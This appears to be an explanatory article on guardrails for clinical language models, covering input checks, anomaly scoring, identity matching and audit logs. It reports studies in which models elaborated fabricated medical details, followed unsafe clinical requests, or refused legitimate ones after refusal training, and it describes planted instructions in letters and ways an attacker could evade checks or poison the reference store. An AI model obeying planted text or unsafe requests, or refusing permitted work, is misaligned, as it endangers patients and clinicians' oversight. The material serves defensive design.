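# Input validation, output constraints and audit logging for clinical language models

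## Clinical language models in use and the points where they fail

A clinical language model reads or writes text related to patient care, drug safety or medical coding. Some are general models like those behind public chatbots, and others have had further training on medical text. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, trace a basic weakness of these models to their method of estimating which text is likely to come next, which produces fluent sentences but does not guarantee that they are true. Hospitals, pharmacies and drug companies therefore surround the model with ordinary software that checks incoming documents, limits what the model may output, refers doubtful cases to a clinician and records each decision. Many writers call such a check a guardrail. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, define a guardrail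 as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on the risks in them.

### What hospitals use them for

Clinical language models have so far been used mostly for paperwork. AI scribes, for example, listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic, the largest vendor of patient record systems, had adopted one by June 2025. This is a generous count because it includes every hospital whose parent health system had introduced a scribe or was still introducing one.

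In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported using at least one of 17 listed AI applications, some of which, such as predicting health risks, do not need a language model. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), draft replies to patients' messages (19%) and assist diagnosis (17%).

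*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used model-drafted replies and nearly always edited the ones they did use. Drug safety work includes translating and summarising the reports of suspected side effects that companies must process. Pharmacists' tasks, such as extracting medication details or spotting dispensing errors, are narrower. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* considers them an easier place to start than autonomous reasoning about drug risks, because staff can check the answers against a structured reference.

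The best-known recent evidence on how often these tools err comes from Ontario. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reported that most of the AI scribes the province had approved produced inaccurate notes. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), all 20 vendors had at least one problem, with more than half producing incorrect medical information, 45% fabricating content and 30% leaving things out. These percentages are shares of vendors, not of notes, and the tests used only two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), so the results don't give an error rate for everyday use.

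Will Falk, a consultant interviewed by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the scribes dated from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the output. The tools have changed since 2024, which is a good reason to distrust the percentages, but his second objection relies heavily on the reviewer.

### One letter from intake to patient record

This section explains the failure points using an invented hospital service with illustrative numbers. The service receives 2,000 letters a day from clinics, other hospitals and family doctors. From these letters, a language model proposes coded diagnoses and medication entries for the patient record. The service releases proposals that pass its checks and refers the rest to a reviewer, who is a clinician or a trained coder. Its coverage is the share of letters that need no referral.

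A cardiologist writes in a letter that her patient, a 71-year-old woman, has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and should take the blood thinner apixaban, 5 mg twice a day. She also mentions that the patient's brother has type 2 diabetes. A correct output contains one diagnosis, atrial fibrillation, and one drug, apixaban.

At intake, software turns the scanned page into text and attaches it to a patient number. The simplest failure is a wrong or incomplete document, such as an invoice or a scan missing its second sheet. A valid letter can also be filed under the wrong patient, and the model should not be relied on to notice. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites work by Klang and colleagues in which six language models made 1.2 million calls to tools in a patient record system and frequently failed to detect mismatched identities. A correctly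 filed document can still contain false content because a doctor copied forward an old drug list or someone planted a hostile sentence.

Software can spot a stray document by comparing its embedding with those of the documents on file. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For example, two cardiology letters have similar embeddings, and a catering invoice should have a very different one. The distance between the new embedding and those on file can serve as an anomaly score, which measures how much the new document differs from the expected ones.

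The software next builds the prompt, the full text given to the model, by joining the hospital's instructions to the text of the letter. The model processes both as one sequence, so a line in the letter worded as an instruction ("list this patient as diabetic") can change the output, whoever put it there. The software can also lose the drug list on the last page if it cuts a long letter at a length limit.

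The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

After "apixaban", the model might give a probability of 0.90 to the token that begins "5 mg" and 0.08 to the one that begins "2.5 mg" (the figures are invented, but both doses exist). These probabilities measure how likely each continuation is, given the prompt and the model's training. They are evidence about the patient's dose only to the extent that likely text is also true.

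Checking the output against a list of valid codes and drug names catches only some errors. It catches an invented drug name, or a code such as I48.7, which looks like a code for atrial fibrillation but does not exist. It misses valid codes and real drugs that are wrong for the patient. The model may output E11, the valid code for type 2 diabetes, when the person with diabetes in this letter is the patient's brother. It may also list amiodarone, a real treatment for atrial fibrillation, when the cardiologist never mentioned it. AI scribes in clinical use make this kind of mistake. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one that replaced a prescribed drug with another of similar name.

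The lists in question are medical terminologies, which are maintained sets of valid concepts and codes, and they serve different purposes:

- ICD-10, from the World Health Organization, sorts diseases into categories for statistics and, in many countries, for billing.
- SNOMED CT is larger and finer. Clinicians use it to record findings, diagnoses and procedures, and it links related concepts to one another.
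- RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives drugs standard names by ingredient, strength and form.
- MedDRA supplies regulators and drug companies with terms for adverse events.

The choice of coding system affects which errors a check can detect. Several SNOMED CT concepts may share a single ICD-10 code, so comparing ICD-10 codes cannot distinguish them.

A real case resembles the invented one at the next step, when the proposal reaches the reviewer. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary from Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests codes and summaries for documents arriving at general practices. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary listed likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with doses,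 and attributed the document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". An NHS representative said that the reviewer had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

He called it a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries. This seems the more useful reading because it focuses on which errors software could have stopped before relying on staff to notice them. A simple lookup would have rejected the hospital's address, but not the diabetes, which is a valid diagnosis with a valid code.

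Human review helps. *For the record*, a review of note-drafting tools, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot than mistakes, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page. Reading 2,000 letters a day at one minute each would take about 33 hours, so the invented hospital wants to refer only some of them for review.

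Once an entry is in the record, other people and systems act on it, as the screening invitation apparently shows, and somebody may later have to trace its source. The London patient could partly do this because the entry carried the label "generated by Annie AI", which identified the tool. To learn whether the fault began with the document, the prompt or the model, an investigator would also need the input text, the model version and the reviewer's changes.

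Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the audit logs in ordinary record systems track activity in the patient record but do not capture the use of AI models. By their count, at least 377 US health systems and providers had piloted or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025, with no broadly adopted standard for recording each use. They propose one, called MedLog. A decision log fills the gap with one entry per model call, recording the input, the output, which checks fired and what followed.

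### Accident and attack

Each of these failures can happen by mistake, and someone can also bring it about on purpose.

| Point of failure | By accident | By attack | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | A clerk scans an invoice | Someone submits a forged letter | Input check |
| False or hostile content | A doctor copies an outdated drug list | Someone hides an instruction in the text | Input check, referral |
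| Invented drug or code | The model completes a familiar pattern | A planted false detail leads the model to elaborate on it | Output limits and checks |
| Valid but wrong code | The brother's diabetes becomes the patient's | A sender words a letter to obtain a better-paid code | Comparison with the letter, referral |
| Unnoticed error | A distracted reviewer accepts the proposal | A flood of doubtful letters makes reviewers hurry | Selective referral |
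| No trace afterwards | The service never stored the prompt | An insider deletes the entry | Protected decision log |

The same defences work against accidental errors and deliberate tampering because they check text, codes and scores, none of which reveals intent. If apixaban has been changed to another drug, the name will not match the letter, whether a bad scan or a forger caused the change. Dong and colleagues likewise include both fabricated content and deliberate misuse among the problems a guardrail may have to handle.

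The detection rate for ordinary misfiled letters is a poor guide to the rate for deliberate attacks. An attacker can reword a letter and send it again until one version passes, whereas a faulty scanner doesn't change its behaviour when a check catches an error. The hospital repairs a faulty scanner, but after an attack it has to preserve the evidence and look for other letters from the same source.

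### How to describe a check

Suppose that 40 of the day's 2,000 letters do not belong in the service. Sensitivity is the share of these bad letters that a check flags, so a check with 90% sensitivity catches 36 and misses 4. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable letters that the check wrongly flags. A 5% rate means 98 false alarms among the other 1,960 letters. Staff then have 134 flagged letters to review, of which 36 (27%) are bad. With only 4 bad letters a day, the same check would still raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 29 would be correct.

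Most such checks produce a score, and the hospital picks the threshold above which a letter counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more bad letters but also stops more good ones. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad letter scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it does not depend on how rare bad letters are, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how many flagged letters will actually be bad.

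*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard checks from soft ones. A hard check has a yes-or-no result, such as whether a code is in ICD-10, and failure stops or diverts the case. A soft check gives a score, which the software compares with a threshold or shows to a reviewer. Designers must also decide what happens if a check crashes or its drug list is unavailable. A system that then withholds the output is said to fail closed.

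Hard checks suit what Hakim and colleagues call never events. The term comes from patient safety, where medical organisations in the US and UK apply it to serious incidents they regard as wholly preventable. For a language model, it means an error that the system must not let through. Their main example is a drug name that appears in the source text but not in the output, or the reverse. The invented hospital might treat any drug missing from the letter as a never event, while leaving a slightly imprecise diagnosis code to a soft check. Calling an error a never event does not guarantee that the hard check will catch it. The check's yes-or-no answer can still be wrong, for instance when the drug list lacks a name.

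Hakim and colleagues, from GSK, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, also combined three checks around one model, which turns Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English narratives for drug-safety staff. An input check scores how much each document differs from earlier case reports. A terminology check, the only hard one, uses MedDRA and a company drug dictionary to compare the drug and adverse event names in the source with those in the output. An uncertainty display uses next-token probabilities to show reviewers where the model had several plausible continuations. Hakim and colleagues released a preprint in July 2024 and published the work in *Scientific Reports* in July 2025. They present it as a proof of concept. The three checks do not include a decision log or constrained decoding (generation that rules out every token leading to an invalid output).

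## Checking that a document belongs

A document belongs in the hospital's service if it is a readable clinical letter about the right patient, in a language in which the hospital has tested the model. Fixed rules can check most of this before the model runs. They take little compute and always give the same result for the same letter. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites this repeatability as a merit of its five rule-based checks, although those inspect a model's outputs, not incoming documents. Statistical scores are useful afterwards for catching unusual documents that no rule covers.

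### Format, language, units and duplicates

Intake software can confirm that the file opens, that the scan yielded text, and that a letter marked "page 1 of 2" has a second page. It can then check for the fields that every letter needs, such as a patient number, a sender and a date. Drug safety departments have an unusually clear version of this rule. According to Hakim and colleagues, a report of a suspected side effect is valid for GSK's safety database only if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected reaction and at least one suspected GSK product. This test would exclude a catering invoice but not a forged report with all four fields filled in.

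A language rule matters because a model may accept input in a language it handles badly. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful). Five small models that a clinic could run on its own computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a large commercial model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. One of the small models answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili.

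The study covers only 128 answers, and answering questions is a different task from coding letters. But *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) reports related weaknesses in a much larger test of 13 models in 15 languages. Phi-4mini, a small model, scored about 91 out of 100 for declining to answer when unsure in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but about 25 in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. The hospital's rule should therefore list the languages in which staff have tested this model, and letters in any other language should go to someone who reads it.

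Range checks catch values that no living patient could have. If a scan loses the decimal point in a potassium result of 4.1 mmol/L, the software reads an impossible 41. The limits have to allow every possible value, including unhealthy ones, or the check will flag the sickest patients. Glucose can reach 45 mmol/L in a diabetic emergency, for example.

Missing units are harder to catch. If the cardiologist's letter gives the patient's weight as "130", that could mean 130 pounds (59 kg) or 130 kg, and a range check would accept both because an adult can weigh either. The difference can affect treatment, because a weight of 60 kg or less is one of three criteria for a lower apixaban dose, and a patient needs to meet two. Comparing the number with the weight already in her record would show which reading is wrong.

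Some evidence suggests that checks work better when they can consult the patient record. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 logged runs of AI agents working in a simulated record system, then had six language models judge the runs. The judges had the most trouble detecting misreported clinical values. Combining them with a rule-based checker that could see the full patient record raised detection of the planted errors to 97%. That figure does not apply to incoming letters, because the errors were in agents' actions, but comparing a reported value with a stored one is the same operation in both cases.

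To find exact copies, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and looks for the same fingerprint among earlier files. Scanning a letter twice produces two different files, so the software has to compare the patient, sender, date and wording instead. Finding duplicates is particularly important in drug safety because a doctor and a patient may both report the same reaction, and counting it twice makes the reaction look more common. *Draft report for Public Consultation* (2025), from CIOMS, an international body that advises on drug safety, lists removing duplicate cases as an example use of AI. The hospital should be cautious about deleting near-copies automatically, because a corrected letter may differ from the original only in the dose.

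### Whether the letter concerns the right patient

The best direct evidence on wrong-patient errors is *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, the preprint by Klang and colleagues with the 1.2 million tool calls. The researchers used emergency department records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of real hospital data. They gave each model ten visit records from one patient and told it to copy the ICD-10 code from each visit's header into the patient's record. The model could write "UNKNOWN" if it was uncertain. In one set of runs, all ten records were genuine. In the others, the researchers altered one of the ten records by swapping in another patient's complete header, changing one digit of the record number, or shifting the age.

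Most models copied the codes anyway. GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs and never detected the two subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the altered numbers and ages. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it omitted responses in 12.6% of cases. An omission keeps a wrong code out of the record, but it doesn't alert staff to a misfiled document. Klang and colleagues conclude that the central danger is "misbinding", where a correct code is attached to the wrong person.

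These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The batches may also have made the task harder. In Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, a single model's accuracy on retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks fell from 73.1% with five tasks at once to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinating program gave each task to a separate worker, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. This is a reason to process one letter per call. Identity checks still belong in ordinary software, which can compare two record numbers without error.

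In the invented hospital, the software would read the record number and date of birth from the letter's header and compare both with the open record before calling the model. This hard check should fail closed, sending the letter to a person if either field differs or is missing. Some numbering schemes also help catch misread numbers. The last digit of an NHS number, for example, is a check digit calculated from the other nine, so a number with a single wrong digit fails immediately instead of pointing to another patient.

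The check should allow small differences in names. People change their names when they marry, clerks abbreviate them, and two hospitals may transliterate the same Arabic name differently. Requiring identical spelling would refer many letters that do belong to the patient, and would affect some groups of patients more than others. If the number and date of birth match, a slightly different name can reasonably pass with a note to the reviewer.

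Designers can also limit which records a model can reach. In Scale AI's *clinicare bench*, a test environment built on MIMIC-IV, agents use tools that retrieve one patient's chart at a time from a database of 364,627 patients. Similar tools in a hospital would stop a model from accidentally opening another patient's record, but they would not help if a clerk had already filed that patient's letter in the chart the model is reading.

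A document's header can match the record while its text describes a different patient, for example when a doctor dictates notes about one patient into another's template. Software can compare the age and sex in the text with those in the record. This check would catch "this 71-year-old woman" in a young man's file but miss a mix-up between two women in their seventies.

### Measuring how unusual a document is

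An anomaly score can catch documents that don't belong but pass every rule. Hakim and colleagues built one from the language model's internal numbers in four steps.

First, the model's encoder, the part that reads the source text, turns each of the document's n tokens into a list of numbers h. Averaging these lists position by position gives a single embedding for the whole document:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

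Second, the software measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from z to the stored embedding of each known document. Third, it selects the k closest. A common version of the score is their average distance, where z₍₁₎ is the nearest stored embedding, z₍₂₎ the next nearest, and so on:

s(z) = ( ‖z − z₍₁₎‖ + ‖z − z₍₂₎‖ + … + ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ ) / k

Fourth, it flags the document if the score is above a threshold. To get a false alarm rate of about 5%, the hospital can score a set of good letters that are not among the stored ones and choose a threshold that 5% of those scores exceed.

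Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three known letters are at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and k is 2. A new letter at (2, 2) is 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its score is 1. An invoice at (6, 5) is about 5.7 and 5.8 units from its two nearest neighbours, so its score is about 5.7. Any threshold between 1 and 5.7 separates the new letter from the invoice.

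Averaging makes the method simple but hides detail. A planted 20-token sentence supplies only 2% of the terms in the average for a 1,000-token letter, so the score is better at detecting a document that doesn't belong than a false statement inside one that looks genuine. The score also can't replace the identity check, because letters about two patients with atrial fibrillation may have almost the same embedding.

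Mahalanobis distance is an alternative that summarises all the known documents by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how the directions vary together:

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The formula gives less weight to distance in directions where good letters already vary a lot. For example, good letters might have a standard deviation of 4 units in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A letter 4 units from the average in the first direction would then score 1, and a letter 4 units away in the second would score 4, even though their Euclidean distances from the average are equal.

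Hospital letters form several clusters. If cardiology letters sit in one place and dermatology letters in another, the overall average may fall in the empty space between them, and a stray document that lands there looks typical. Using a separate average for each clinic fixes this but requires enough letters from each. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes many letters, because for embeddings with 1,024 dimensions it has 524,800 distinct entries. Nearest-neighbour distance assumes no particular shape, but the service has to store an embedding of every reference document and search through them.

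Perplexity uses the text's probability and needs no stored documents. For a document of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ] / n )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 20 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled scans score high, which is useful, but so do lists of rare drugs and a consultant's private abbreviations. A fluent forgery can score low. Hakim and colleagues used perplexity to choose a translation model, not to screen documents. Further training on case reports reduced the chosen model's perplexity from about 2,720 to 1.43.

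A hospital may have to build such a score itself. In a comparison of six guardrail toolkits by Dong and colleagues, only Guardrails AI is marked as handling out-of-distribution input, meaning documents unlike those a model was trained on.

### How well the distance score worked

In their preprint, Hakim and colleagues tested their distance score on 80 genuine side-effect reports from their training and validation data and 25 texts that did not belong: 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles, 7 fake Japanese case reports in a format similar to the real ones, 2 Japanese texts unrelated to drug safety, and 2 texts in other languages. They scored each text by its distance from stored training reports.

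The foreign texts were typically further from the stored reports than the genuine ones were, with three exceptions. The score separated foreign texts from genuine validation reports with an AUROC of 0.80. Leaving the training reports out of this comparison was sensible, because the score measures closeness to those same reports, and a stored report has a distance of zero from itself.

The result is encouraging for a method that needs no examples of bad documents, but 25 foreign texts are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91 if the comparison includes all 80 genuine texts, and a slightly wider one if it includes fewer.

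The choice of foreign texts matters as much as their number. More than half were encyclopaedia articles, which few hospitals need to screen for. The seven fake reports are closer to what an attacker would send, but Hakim and colleagues report a single AUROC for all the foreign texts, so readers cannot tell whether the score separates forged reports from real ones.

### What this would mean for 2,000 letters

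Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 letters are foreign and the invented hospital's score has an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC alone does not determine how many foreign letters the hospital would catch, so the calculation also needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that scores for good and foreign letters are both normally distributed with the same spread.

Measure the scores in standard deviations, with good letters centred on 0 and foreign letters on d. The difference between a random foreign score and a random good one then has mean d and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

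AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an AUROC of 0.80, d is 1.19, so the average foreign letter scores only a little over one standard deviation above the average good one. A 5% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 1.645. The share of foreign letters above that threshold is 1 − Φ(1.645 − 1.19), or about 32%.

The hospital would catch about 6 of its 20 foreign letters and flag 99 of the 1,980 good ones. Only about 6% of the flagged letters would be foreign. The table gives the results for several thresholds:

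| False alarm rate | Foreign letters caught, out of 20 | Good letters flagged, out of 1,980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3 | 20 |
| 5% | about 6 | 99 |
| 10% | about 9 | 198 |
| 36% | 16 | about 720 |

These numbers are very uncertain because the test was small. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 would catch about 17% of the foreign letters, and one with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch about 60%.

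The assumption of normal scores also matters, and it may well be wrong. A score could rank 60% of foreign texts above every good letter but fail to distinguish the other 40% from good letters. Its AUROC would also be 0.80 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but at a 5% false alarm rate it would catch 62% of foreign texts, nearly twice as many as with normal scores. A mixture of obvious strays, such as invoices, and careful forgeries could easily produce this pattern. The hospital would then catch most of the invoices but hardly any of the forgeries. The hospital needs to measure detection separately for each kind of bad document, using its own letters and chosen threshold.

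The threshold should also depend on what happens to a flagged letter. Hakim and colleagues suggest that a system could discard a high-scoring document automatically or flag it for review. Automatic discarding would be reckless in this hospital, because 99 of the roughly 105 flagged letters are good. Review is safer, but a person who finds nothing wrong with 94% of flagged letters may start approving them without much thought.

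### Who gets the false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate is an average, and some genuine letters are more likely than others to be flagged. The nearest-neighbour score is low when the store holds many similar letters. A letter about a child with a rare metabolic disease may have only three comparable letters in the store. If k is 10, at least seven of its nearest neighbours are about something else, which raises the average distance even though the letter is genuine.

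Specialist clinics can have the same problem when they join the service. *Building Models of Neurological Language* (Watkins, 2025) describes neurological imaging reports as having an idiosyncratic style and their own vocabulary, including specialised phrases such as "small vessel ischaemia". Watkins did not test an anomaly score on these reports, but the first neurology letters would probably look unusual compared with a store of general medical letters. Letters in a minority language are at risk for the same reason. Using perplexity instead would not avoid this, because a model usually assigns lower probabilities to text in a language that was scarce in its training data.

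The average can hide this. Suppose 100 of the 1,980 good letters come from such groups, and the check wrongly flags 40 of them and 59 of the other 1,880. The total is still 99 and the overall rate still 5%, but the rates are 40% for the small groups and about 3% for everyone else. A patient in a small group is then about 13 times as likely to have a good letter held back, which delays the recording of her new diagnosis or medication. Reviewers might also come to associate her clinic with false alarms, and then overlook its misfiled letters.

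Some of these letters may need extra review because of their language. The results of Gabriel and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model may handle a letter badly even when it belongs in the service. This is a reason for a separate rule about languages, with a reviewer who can read them. An anomaly flag shows only that the document is unusual, so the reviewer may spend the time looking for a filing error that isn't there.

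The hospital can measure false alarm rates separately by clinic, language and type of disease, and add reviewed letters from the groups with high rates to its store. It can also set separate thresholds, although raising the threshold for a small clinic lets more of its stray documents through. These methods will work poorly for very small groups, because a few letters a year are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

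### Why thresholds age

A hospital sets the threshold using existing letters, but letters change as clinics revise their templates, new drugs appear and other hospitals join the service. Suppose a new template raises the scores of good letters by half a standard deviation. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, the false alarm rate at the same threshold rises from 5% to almost 13%, or about 250 good letters a day. Hakim and colleagues drew their genuine test reports from the same collection as the stored ones, so their AUROC doesn't measure how well the score would perform as documents change.

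Changing the embedding model has a more abrupt effect. The new model's embeddings are not comparable with the old ones, so the hospital has to recompute every stored embedding and set the threshold again. A team that treats the change as a routine software update could easily forget these steps.

Adding each accepted letter to the store automatically would keep it current but would also preserve mistakes. Once a few invoices have slipped through, the next invoice has close neighbours and gets a low score. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless but unusual documents first, then hostile ones in the same style. The hospital should add only letters that a person has confirmed, and reset the threshold using a recent sample of them. Between resets, it can check the decision log for drift.

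## Documents that carry false facts or planted instructions

A week after the cardiologist's letter, an urgent care clinic writes to the invented hospital about the same 71-year-old woman. A doctor there has started her on amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, for a chest infection. The letter ends with "No known drug allergies. Please update your records." Her record lists a severe reaction to penicillin in 2014, and amoxicillin is a penicillin.

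This letter passes every intake check. The record number and date of birth match, the dose is ordinary, and the anomaly score is low because the wording resembles that of thousands of other clinic letters. These checks test a document's form and its similarity to other documents, and a false sentence can pass on both counts. "No known drug allergies", for example, is a stock phrase in genuine letters, so it can look normal even when it is false.

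A letter can mislead the model with an invented finding, an unsafe order, or text addressed to the model instead of a clinician. This is often accidental. For example, the clinic's software may print "no known drug allergies" whenever a nurse leaves that field blank. Digital Health Insights points out that honest documentation errors can also spread when AI carries text forward into documents nobody checks closely, such as discharge instructions.

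### Invented findings

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested leading models with invented medical details and published the results in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the models these cases first on their own, then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

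One study tested six models on 300 cases containing invented medical details. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* lists examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One answer described the nonexistent Helkand disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

Without the caution, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). The caution lowered the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o from 53% to 23%. EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* reports that the average across all six models fell less, from 66% to 44%. This is a one-third reduction, although a senior author told Mount Sinai that the caution cut errors nearly in half.

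How much this matters for real letters is debatable. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classifies the study as not mimicking real practice because the study misrepresents facts on purpose. Few real letters mention a disease that doesn't exist, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday error rates. But the made-up terms are easier to catch than most false facts. A lookup in SNOMED CT would reject Helkand disease, but it would miss a false statement about penicillin allergy, because both the allergy and its absence are valid entries.

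A later study in *The Lancet Digital Health* used more realistic documents. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database. One recommendation advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Across more than a million prompts, the nine models often repeated the fabricated advice. Eyal Klang, a senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the wording of a claim affects these models more than whether it is correct.

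Newer models may not be better at handling fabricated details. Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, a software vendor's page, reports a 65% failure rate for GPT-5 on the fabricated-detail test, worse than GPT-4o's 53%. The figure needs confirmation from a better source, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

### Unsafe orders

The clinic's letter also asks the hospital to update its records, which in this case would mean deleting a real allergy. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) measured how often 20 models comply with unsafe requests and whether a short safety reminder helps. They released a preprint in March and published the study in *Communications Medicine* in September.

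The researchers used 501 scenarios written from 50 templates and 100 cases based on real discharge recommendations from MIMIC-IV. In one discharge case, the recommendation in the chart was to repeat blood tests within a week, but the prompt contained a request not to arrange them, to reduce workload. The model had to choose among four actions, two potentially harmful and two safe. The request was either neutral or came with one of six kinds of pressure, such as urgency or an order from a superior. The reminder was to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if any choice conflicted with policy or patient safety.

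The study tested 20 models on 601 cases, using seven framings in three wordings each and four reminder settings (none, or one of three versions). It repeated each combination ten times, which produced 10,096,800 answers. The table gives the share of potentially harmful choices.

| Cases | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Written scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% |
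| Discharge cases | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The overall figures mostly reflect the written scenarios, which outnumber the discharge cases five to one. The discharge cases are more relevant to a hospital that reads letters. In those cases, the reminder roughly halved the rate of harmful choices, but almost one in four choices was still harmful. Market Business News reports that 19 of the 20 models improved, and that the published paper is presented as a proof of concept and does not estimate risk in working systems.

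Pressure had a much smaller effect than the request itself. In the discharge cases without a reminder, the rate of harmful choices ranged from 44.4% when the request was neutral to 48.6% under the most effective kind of pressure. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites the study as showing that social pressure raised harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%, but those are the rates for orders from a superior with and without the reminder.

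Repeating the same question could also change the answer. The model's choice stayed in the same category in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, but some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tests each case once can therefore miss a problem. If a model makes the harmful choice in 10% of runs on a case, one run will miss it 90% of the time, and ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, the researchers recommend automated safety tests before deployment and after every model update.

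Every case in the study contained an unsafe request, so the results can't show how often the reminder would make a model question a sound one. This matters because doctors often have good reasons to cancel a test. Other work suggests that extra caution can produce many false alarms. According to Science-Based Medicine, false positives in the *Lancet Digital Health* study reached 62% when researchers asked models to spot fallacies.

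Training a model to refuse has a similar drawback. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes models that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the knowledge to see the problem, and that improved after targeted training. The newsletter writer iccn, apparently discussing the same study in *Three frontier models were asked*, reports that of two models trained this way, one refused 5 of 20 legitimate requests and the other refused 8.

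The invented hospital should include a reminder in the prompt, since it adds only one sentence. The hospital cannot rely on the reminder alone, so it also needs defences that don't depend on how the model responds.

### Screening letters for instructions

The hospital can run a classifier, usually a smaller model, that scores each letter for text addressed to a language model. Letters with high scores go to a person instead of the main model. This can stop crude or accidental cases, such as a line left over from another AI tool's prompt, but it doesn't catch false facts.

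Such a classifier is difficult to use on medical letters because they are full of legitimate instructions. "Stop aspirin" and "repeat potassium in one week" are orders from one clinician to another, and "please update your records" could be meant for a clerk or for software. If 2 of the day's 2,000 letters contained planted text, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would probably catch both but would also flag about 20 ordinary letters.

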